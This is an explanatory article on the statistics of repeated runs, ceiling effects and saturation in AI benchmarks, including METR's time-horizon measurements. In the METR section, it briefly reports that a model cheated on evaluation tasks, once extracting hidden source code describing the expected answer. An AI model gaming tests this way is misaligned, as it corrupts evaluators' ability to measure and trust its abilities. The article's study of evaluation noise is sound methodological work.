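# Ceiling Effects and Variance in AI Benchmarks: How Many Repeated Runs an Evaluation Needs

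## What varies when an AI benchmark is run again?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, such as exam questions, coding problems or assignments for a software agent, with a rule that marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Developers and outside evaluators use the score, which is the average result over the tasks, to compare models and to judge whether a model has reached some level of ability. The same model will usually score a little higher or lower when it repeats the same tasks. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text and picks each one partly at random, so two attempts at one problem can diverge early and end in different answers. Factors outside the model can also change the results of agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable web services, time limits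 and loose answer-matching among the causes of this variation.

A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task. The *suite* is the whole set of tasks, and a *full run* is one attempt at every task in it. Evaluators choose very different numbers of full runs for different suites. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, used ten full runs of the mathematics test AIME25, which has 30 problems, but only one of MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions. Two kinds of chance affect a model's score, and repeated runs reduce only one of them.

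### One task

Take one task and one model under fixed settings. In a very long series of runs the model would pass some share p of them. That share is the *success rate* of the task for this model; another model, or the same model with another prompt, has another p. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average result is p. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p. A fail lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the *variance*, is therefore

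$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is on the same scale as the results. It is 0.5 for the coin-flip task and 0.3 for the task with p = 0.9.

An evaluator doesn't know p in advance and estimates it by averaging several runs. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of that average, or how much it would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole set of runs. When the runs are independent, the average of R runs has variance p(1 − p)/R, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. For the coin-flip task, the standard error is 0.16 after ten runs and 0.05 after a hundred.

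A *95% confidence interval* is, in the simplest recipe, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An evaluator who built such intervals again and again would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. Fifty passes in a hundred runs give an interval from 0.40 to 0.60. (The recipe works badly with few runs or with rates close to 0 or 1, where better interval methods exist.)

### Four tasks

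Now suppose a suite has four tasks, and the model's success rates on them are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Success rate p | Variance of one run, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.1406 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0756 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2756 |
| **Mean: 0.625** | **Mean: 0.1075** | **Mean: 0.1269** |

The average run variance, $V_{run}$, is 0.1075. It produces *run noise*, which is the change in score when the same model gives different results on the same tasks. The coin-flip task alone contributes more than half of this variance. The between-task variance, $V_{task}$, is 0.1269. It produces *task noise*, which is the change in score when another sample of equally suitable tasks is easier or harder. The task that the model always passes adds nothing to the run variance but a good deal to the between-task variance.

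The two figures add up to 0.2344, which is the variance of a single run of a task chosen at random from the four. Such a run passes with probability 0.625, so its variance is 0.625 × (1 − 0.625). The split divides that total into a part due to the choice of task and a part due to chance in the run itself.

### Two targets, two error bars

How uncertain is the score of a suite with N tasks and R runs of each? It depends on what the score is meant to describe. If the target is the suite itself, the average success rate on exactly these N tasks, then a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks and only run noise counts:

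$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{V_{run}}{N R}.$$

If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, each one also brings in its own distance from the population mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{task} + \frac{V_{run}}{R}\right).$$

Extra runs shrink only the last term. Extra tasks shrink everything. To see the difference in numbers, enlarge the example to 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and let the wider population have the same mix. The 95% intervals around the score, in percentage points, are then:

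| Runs per task | Target: this suite | Target: the population of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 6.4 | ± 9.5 |
| 5 | ± 2.9 | ± 7.5 |
| 20 | ± 1.4 | ± 7.1 |
| unlimited | 0 | ± 7.0 |

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every full run scores exactly 50%, so the model's score on that fixed suite has no uncertainty. But if the suite is 100 tasks sampled from a larger population, the same 50% has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate of the model's score on that population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if both models' answers never vary between runs, the second is not reliably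 better, since another hundred questions could easily reverse the order.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators choose which target to use and should state their choice.

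Wang and Ye disagree about how often task noise belongs in the error bar. Wang holds that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so their error bars should include task noise. The exception is something like a driving theory test, whose questions are public and which candidates may simply memorise. Ye treats the suite as fixed more often, and counts a comparison of two models on the same published problems as a question about those problems. The population reading also assumes that the problems are a random sample, which in practice they may not be. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent problems from the coding site LeetCode, and for that reason they call the population reading an idealisation and report results under both readings.

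The objection applies to most suites, since people wrote or collected the tasks rather than sampling them at random. But it doesn't justify leaving task noise out of a claim about general ability, because that treats the noise as zero. The fixed-suite formula is right for a narrower question, such as whether a new version of a model has got worse on a company's own test suite.

### Where the formulas come from

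The arithmetic is much older than language models. Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, set it out for language model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assuming that the questions come from an unseen "super-population". The paper gives standard errors for a single score, for the difference between two models and for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On the reading test DROP, correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derived the population formula again from a two-step model, in which each question gets a random success rate and then random answers at that rate. They write the run variance as the mean minus its square minus the between-task variance, which for the four tasks is 0.625 − 0.3906 − 0.1269 = 0.1075, the same value as before.

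Later work mostly measured the noise. Wang measured both kinds for pairs of models across many suites, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for 16 models on 99 coding problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found in 60,000 agent runs that single-run scores on the coding suite SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run selected.

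Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent observations is a mistake that persists. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks five times each would then count 500 independent observations. In the example above, that would give an interval of ± 4.2 points, too wide for the fixed suite (± 2.9) and far too narrow for the population (± 7.5). Miller warns against this because five answers to one question are not equivalent to answers to five independent questions. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless print the pooled formula for the standard error and, a few paragraphs later, the correct split, apparently without noticing that the two disagree whenever tasks differ in difficulty and each has more than one run.

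### Estimating the two parts

The evaluator sees pass counts and never the success rates themselves. The observed pass rate $\hat p_i$ of task i has to stand in for $p_i$, and simply plugging it into p(1 − p) gives too small a number. Take two runs of the coin-flip task. Half the time they disagree, the observed rate is 0.5 and the product is 0.25; the other half of the time they agree and the product is zero. On average that makes 0.125, half the true variance. Multiplying by R/(R − 1) repairs it, and Zhou and colleagues do so. With $c_i$ for the number of passes in the R runs of task i, their estimator comes to

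$$\hat V_{run} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i\,(R-c_i)}{R\,(R-1)}.$$

The between-task part has the opposite fault. Observed pass rates differ between tasks partly through luck, so their sample variance $s^2(\hat p)$ is too large, and the estimator subtracts the leftover run noise:

$$\hat V_{task} = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat V_{run}}{R}.$$

(The sample variance divides by N − 1 rather than N because it estimates the population's spread from a sample.) Wang derives equivalent corrections and tests what happens without them. With five answers per question on the mathematics suite MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of the between-task variance in a comparison of two models was off by about 70%, even when resampling expanded the data to 2,000 questions, because adding tasks does not remove a bias that every task shares.

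Suppose the four tasks have 5, 4, 3 and 0 passes out of five runs each. The formulas estimate a run variance of 0.125 and a between-task variance of 0.162. The true rates give 0.1075 and, with N − 1 in the denominator, 0.169. The estimates are close partly by luck. The hardest task has a true run variance of 0.09 but added nothing to the estimate because all five of its runs failed, which happens 59% of the time when the success rate is 0.1. The between-task estimate can also be negative when the tasks are nearly equal in difficulty.

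One run per task isn't enough to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. An error bar for the wider population of tasks can still be calculated, because the spread of the N single results already contains both. Miller divides the sample variance of those results by N and takes the square root. With several runs per task, the same formula applies to the task averages. An error bar for the fixed suite needs at least two runs per task.

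### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) condenses the split into one number, the share of the total variance of single-run results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{V_{task}}{V_{task} + V_{run}}.$$

For the four tasks, the ICC is 0.1269/0.2344, or 0.54. It is 1 when the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and 0 when every task has the same success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues borrowed the measure from psychometrics and medical research, where it is used to assess how well repeated measurements of the same person agree. They compare two imaginary evaluations that both have an accuracy of 73% but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The total variance is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 in both, so the run variance is about 0.067 in the first and 0.138 in the second, about twice as much.

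The ICC can be a misleading measure of consistency. A model that passes each task 99% of the time is very consistent, but its ICC is zero because the tasks do not differ. The ICC also depends on what the groups are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an ICC for differences between configurations of an agent, after subtracting each task's mean. This removes task difficulty, which is the whole numerator of the ICC above, so values from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

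### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most evaluators want to know which of two models is better. The crude way is to compute the variance of each score and add them. A *paired comparison* first takes the difference between the models on each task and then works with those differences. For models A and B the between-task part becomes

$$V_{task}(A-B) = V_{task}(A) + V_{task}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B),$$

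where the covariance is large when both models find the same tasks hard. Give a second model success rates of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 on the four tasks. Separately, the two between-task variances add up to 0.234. The differences are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and their variance is only 0.005. The run variances, 0.1075 and 0.0925, still add up to 0.2, since one model's luck has nothing to do with the other's.

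Real pairs of models seldom agree this closely. In Miller's milder example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the models is 0.5, and there is no run noise. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third without requiring extra runs. Because pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty but not run noise, extra runs usually help a comparison more than a single score. Pairing doesn't help an evaluator who cares only about the fixed suite, because that error bar never included task noise.

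### Ceilings and thresholds

The term *ceiling effect* comes from psychological testing. If an exam is too easy for the people who take it, their marks bunch at the top and the examiner can no longer tell the good from the excellent. The effect "reduces the possible amount of variation in the variable", according to a dictionary definition quoted in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*. *The General Hopelessness Scale*, which introduces a new questionnaire, follows a guideline that a ceiling effect exists when 15% or more of respondents get the highest possible score.

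On an AI benchmark, the ceiling effect is the loss of measurable differences between models when their results cluster near the highest possible score. A suite is *saturated* when its top models score near the practical maximum and evaluators cannot reliably tell them apart. The 15% rule has no obvious counterpart here because it counts people in a large sample. Psychologists were also concerned with variation between test-takers, but on a benchmark the variation between runs of a single model shrinks too, because the variance p(1 − p) falls to zero as the probability of success p approaches 1.

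Evaluators use *threshold* for two unrelated things. A *near-threshold task* is one that the model passes on some runs and fails on others, with a success rate around one half. Zhou and colleagues note that run noise is largest there. A *pass mark* is the score or success rate on which a decision depends, such as a 95% success rate required for release. A task with a success rate of 0.95 is on that pass mark, but its run variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the 0.25 for a task with a success rate of 0.5. The two senses coincide only when the pass mark is about 50%, and a suite's score can be within a point of the pass mark even if none of its tasks is near-threshold.

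## Why does measured variance shrink near a perfect score, and is the score then more precise?

A pass-or-fail result can only be 0 or 1, so the results of a model that nearly always passes vary little. For a success rate p, the run variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99. When p is close to 1, the variance nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − p, so a model that fails half as often has about half the variance.

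A high score limits run variance for a whole suite in the same way. The suite's run variance and between-task variance add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so at a score of 98% the run variance can be anywhere from zero to 0.0196. It is 0.0196 if every task has a success rate of 0.98, and zero if the model always passes 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other two.

The standard error also shrinks, but more slowly than the failure rate. With 100 runs of one task, it is 5 percentage points at p = 0.5, 2.2 points at 0.95 and 1 point at 0.99. At 0.99, the standard error is as large as the failure rate, which is also 1%. Such a result gives a good estimate of how often the model succeeds, but it barely distinguishes a model that fails once in fifty runs from one that fails once in five hundred.

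### Pilots without a failure

Evaluators who want to know how many runs they need often start with a *pilot*, a small first round of runs, and plan the main evaluation from its variance. Near the ceiling, the pilot may contain no failures at all. Suppose a model fails a task 0.5% of the time. The chance that 100 runs show no failure is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.61. The corrected estimator, with its factor R/(R − 1), then gives these results:

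| Failures in 100 runs | Probability | Estimated run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0198 |
| 3 or more | 0.01 | 0.0294 or more |

The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the true variance of 0.005. But any single pilot gives either zero, which is the most common result, or at least twice the true variance. An evaluator who puts the zero into the standard error formula will conclude that a single run is enough. The pilot would need 598 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A pilot with no failures makes a high failure rate unlikely, but it can't provide a usable variance estimate for planning.

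On a suite, the evaluator can pool failures across tasks, which helps, but the estimate may still depend on very few tasks. If a model always passes 95 of 100 tasks and has a success rate of 0.6 on each of the other five, its expected score is 98%. The average run variance is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, all of it from those five tasks, and the standard error of one full run is 1.1 points.

Comparing runs task by task is less likely to miss the noise than comparing total scores. Two full runs of this suite have the same total score 25% of the time, because a task that changes from pass to fail can offset another that changes from fail to pass. An evaluator who compares only the totals would then estimate the noise as zero. A task-by-task comparison would find no change only 4% of the time, and it needs no extra runs, only a record of which tasks passed.

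### A steady score is a weak measure of ability

The small spread near the ceiling is real for the fixed suite. If an evaluator repeats the 100 tasks above with the same model, prompt and settings, the score will land within two points of 98% about 99% of the time. But this small error does not mean that the suite measures the model's ability precisely, for example how far it is ahead of another model or how it would do on harder tasks.

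The percentage scale hides the problem because its steps are compressed near the top. A common alternative is the *log-odds* scale. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a success rate of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%, and they have no upper limit. To convert a small error in the score into log-odds, multiply it by the slope of the log-odds curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). For n independent runs at a common success rate, this gives

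$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{log-odds}) \approx \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The term p(1 − p) is now in the denominator. As it shrinks, the score becomes steadier and the log-odds become less certain. With 100 runs, the numbers are:

| Success rate | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error in log-odds | Score after a gain of one log-odds unit | Runs needed for a log-odds error of 0.20 |
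|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 73.1% | 100 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 96.1% | 278 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 98.1% | 526 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 | 99.3% | 1,276 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 99.6% | 2,525 |

The standard error falls from 5 points at a score of 50% to 1.4 points at 98%, but improvements become harder to detect because they shrink much more. A model that improves by one log-odds unit gains 23 points if it starts at 50% and only 1.3 points if it starts at 98%. The first gain is more than four times the standard error of the starting score, and the second is less than one standard error.

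The approximate standard error of the log-odds understates the uncertainty when the success rate is close to 100%. At a success rate of 98%, the approximation gives an error of 0.71 for 100 runs, but about 13% of all sets of 100 runs contain no failures, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite.

The argument holds on any scale where a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% counts as a substantial improvement, not just on the log-odds scale. For example, a company that plans to use a model 10,000 times on exactly these tasks can reasonably count failures instead. An improvement from 98% to 99.3% would cut them from 200 to about 75, but 100 runs still can't reliably tell the two models apart.

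The same relation appears in *item response theory*, a family of models that psychologists use to design exams. In these models, the chance of passing a question depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. *Item information* measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of ability. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, it equals p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information over all questions, which matches the log-odds formula.

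For a question with success rate p, the expression p(1 − p) describes both the noise in the answer and the information it provides. Both depend on how uncertain the answer is beforehand, and an examiner learns nothing from an answer that was certain in advance. A hundred questions with a success rate of 0.98 together provide 1.96 units of information, less than the 2.5 units provided by ten questions with a success rate of 0.5.

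### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this loss of resolution in 60 text benchmarks drawn from developers' evaluation reports, widely cited papers and further searches. Much as above, they define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. The definition doesn't include human performance, since two models can both outperform people and still differ measurably from each other.

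The paper calls it *stagnation* when the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, for example when five models all score about 30%. Current training methods, faults in the benchmark or too much noise may cause this shared limit. A better model could still score far higher, whereas on a suite where every model scores 98%, even a perfect model would gain only two points.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and compare the gap with its estimated uncertainty:

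$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index S is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The "effective" test size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of questions n. The ordinary formula would use n itself, but benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so the largest would have tiny standard errors. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation.

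The choice of effective test size can put the same leaderboard in the lowest, middle or highest category of the index. Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. If the effective size is the square root of the number of questions, or 100, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points and the index is 0.48, in the middle category. The paper also tests two extremes. With the full 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.35 points and the index is practically zero. If the calculation ignores test size altogether, the index is 0.99.

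Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity check supports the same conclusion. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little under the alternatives, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. But only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used the full test size, 23% when they ignored test size, and 48% when they replaced the top five models with the top three. They note that most moves were between neighbouring categories and consider the signal stable. That is fair for the ranking, but the count of 29 is much less reliable.

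The assumed uncertainty is probably too large as well. If five equally good models had independent, normally distributed errors of the size in the formula, the gap between the best and the worst would average about 1.6 times $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$. An index of 0.7 requires a gap below 0.6 times $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$, which would happen by chance about one time in forty. Nearly half of the benchmarks had a gap that small. One likely reason is the square root. Another is that the formula treats the scores as independent, although all models answer the same questions.

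The index also has no term for the ceiling. It uses the best observed score in place of the highest possible one, so it ignores the second half of the definition and includes stagnated benchmarks along with saturated ones. For the same gap between scores, the index is even higher for a stagnated benchmark. If the two scores in the example were 50% and 47%, still three points apart, the index would rise from 0.48 to 0.84, because p(1 − p) is larger in the middle of the scale. The 29 benchmarks are best understood as those whose leading models have similar scores, whether or not those scores are near the ceiling.

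Three of the study's findings about the causes of saturation need similar care. Larger test sets had lower saturation, but test size is part of the index's formula, so a larger test lowers the index even if nothing else changes. Of the benchmarks more than 60 months old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past 24 months, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them.

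### METR's time horizon at the edge of its tasks

The clearest case of a major measurement that reached its ceiling comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It expresses ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff run each model six times on each task, fit a curve that relates success to task length, and read off where the curve crosses 50%. The formula for the curve is

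$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Tasks that are much shorter than the horizon have a p close to 1 and little item information. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains the consequence without the mathematics: METR needs tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, so as to bracket its ability from both sides.

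By early 2026, METR's suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that near-saturation of the suite made the interval "blow up", and that she didn't take the specific number literally.

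The suite could do little to limit the horizon estimate from above, because it had no tasks that Opus 4.6 could be expected to fail nearly always. The model had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 in METR's formula. The formula then predicts that the model would succeed on 37% of attempts at a 30-hour task, and no task in the suite is longer than that.

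METR tested the next model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and estimated an even longer horizon of "at least 16 hours". The website Tokenfeed gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

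This interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6: its upper end is about six times its lower end, compared with twelve times for the earlier model. That doesn't mean METR measured the stronger model better. METR calculates the intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and resampling can't add a task longer than 30 hours. The upper limit of 55 hours is extrapolated from the fitted curve, and it would be wrong if success on longer tasks falls faster or more slowly than the curve predicts.

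In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had really failed a few of them. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

This happens because the formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, say 99.9%, so each failure there weighs heavily in the fit and makes the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it, and crosses 80% at a shorter one. When METR removed the failures, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

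If models occasionally fail tasks of any difficulty, a few failures on the easiest ones can distort the estimate at the hard end. The item-information argument that easy tasks contribute almost nothing holds only if the formula for the curve is right. METR tried several fixes, including capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, a limit based loosely on research showing that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Across all the methods it tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

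The choice of tasks made a similar difference. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from a handful of machine learning research problems, on which it did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on these problems. METR took the result as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter.

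More runs would not have fixed this. METR looked at GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model's average success rate was near one half, but it passed about a third of the tasks every time and failed another third every time. Its results varied only on the remaining third.

METR (2026) encountered a different difficulty in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When only a few long tasks determine the horizon, counting such a run as a pass rather than a fail greatly affects the result.

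In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that the update includes tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite. Adding longer tasks is the obvious way to address a ceiling, but estimated lengths are less reliable than timed ones. In its March note, METR found that 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 40 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. The longest tasks in a suite are the most likely to have labels that are too high, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest.

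### When the practical ceiling is below 100%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. A task is broken if correct solutions fail it, for instance because the answer key is wrong or an automatic test checks for something that isn't in the instructions.

Suppose 5 tasks in a suite of 100 are broken in this way and a model solves all the others every time. It scores 95% on every full run, and its run variance is zero because it fails the same five tasks each time. The evaluator may conclude that 95% is a stable limit of the model's ability. A second model with a success rate of 0.95 on every task of an intact suite has the same average score, but it fails different tasks on different runs, and its run variance is 0.0475.

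Repeated runs can distinguish these two cases. A model with a 0.95 success rate on an ordinary task would fail all five runs in about one of every three million sets of five, so a task that the model fails on every run needs another explanation. The task may be broken or too hard for the model. Both produce the same pass counts, so someone has to read the task and its test to find out which it is. A task that several strong models fail every time should be among the first that the evaluator inspects.

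A false ceiling also distorts the calculations for high scores. Suppose a model scores 94% on the suite with five broken tasks. Its log-odds are 2.8 when measured against a perfect score, but 4.5 on the 95 tasks that can be passed, since it passed 94 of them. An evaluator who uses 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056 as the run variance will get a figure that is far too high, because the five broken tasks contribute no variance and the true figure can't be much above 0.01.

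SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the fix, or too wide, checking for things outside the problem description. Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that a plateau can come from faults in the evaluation.

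That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. If no model could pass any of them, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. But Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, which leaves only about 30 failures, so it must have passed at least 50 of the tasks with flawed tests. A flawed test can still accept some correct solutions, and some models may have happened to write one of those. But OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a narrow test. The last ten points on a suite like this may therefore partly measure memorization. Low variance between runs would not be evidence against this, since a memorized answer is likely to pass every time.

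## Why does a variance measured on an easy suite mislead on a harder one?

An evaluator wants a standard error of one percentage point on a suite of 50 tasks, and the model passes each task 98% of the time. The run variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so the score of one full run has a standard deviation of √(0.0196/50), or 2.0 points. Four full runs bring the standard error down to 1 point. The evaluator then moves to a harder suite of 50 tasks, where the model passes each task half the time, and again does four runs. The run variance is now 0.25, and the standard deviation of one full run is 7.1 points. Four runs therefore give a standard error of 3.5 points, and reaching 1 point would take 50 runs.

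The problem is worse if the evaluator also keeps the easy suite's error bar. Suppose two models each get four runs. On the easy suite, a gap of more than 2.7 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. On the harder suite, two equally good models would differ by more than that about 58% of the time, and each time the evaluator would wrongly conclude that one was better.

The variance measured on the easy suite was correct for that suite, but it was small because the model scored near the ceiling. On harder tasks the model no longer scores near the ceiling, so the variance can be larger.

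### The expected score does not repair the plan

Guessing the average score on the new suite doesn't fix this, because an average only sets an upper limit on the run variance. If the guess is 50%, the formula m(1 − m) gives a limit of 0.25, and planning for that variance leads to 50 runs. But if the model always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, as in Ye's extreme case, there is no run noise, and 49 of those runs are unnecessary.

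All the suites below have 50 tasks and an average success rate of 50%:

| Success rates of the tasks | Run variance | Standard deviation of one full run (points) | Full runs for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 50 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 5.8 | 34 |
| Half 0.8, half 0.2 | 0.16 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.0475 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

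The intraclass correlation (ICC) captures the difference between these rows. Since the run variance and the between-task variance add up to m(1 − m), the run variance is

$$V_{run} = (1-\mathrm{ICC})\,m(1-m).$$

To plan the number of runs, an evaluator therefore needs either the average and the ICC on the new suite or the distribution of success rates across its tasks. That distribution depends on the model and settings as well as the tasks.

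Some real suites come close to the divided case. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran its baseline agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in none of the runs, 10 in all of them, and 35 in some. Its average success rate was 19.5%. If every task had had that success rate, about 23 would have gone unsolved in all eight runs, instead of 83. The standard deviation of the average over four full runs was 1.0 points, but the formula that uses only the average success rate gives 1.75 points. An evaluator who planned with that formula would do about three times as many runs as necessary.

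*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The model scored 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different result in the second run. Two runs of a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of changed tasks, 0.087, estimates the run variance. That is about a third of 0.249, the maximum possible with an average score of 52.5%. Most of the changes were on tasks of medium or high difficulty.

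GPT-5.1's results varied far more between runs on *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about a scientific simulator. Over four runs, it answered 42 questions correctly every time and 40 incorrectly every time, and its results on the other 118 varied. If its success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 40% of questions would have the same result in all four runs, close to the observed 41%. The run variance may therefore be near 0.17, twice the figure for GPT-5 mini.

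An agent's average score can be a poor guide to its variance, even when the tasks are identical. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two agents on SWE-bench Verified. In a typical run, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks, and Devstral-2, with different agent software, solved 63.5%. The upper limits on their variance, m(1 − m), are almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.232. But over five runs, DeepSWE-preview solved 37% of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others, compared with only 27% for Devstral-2.

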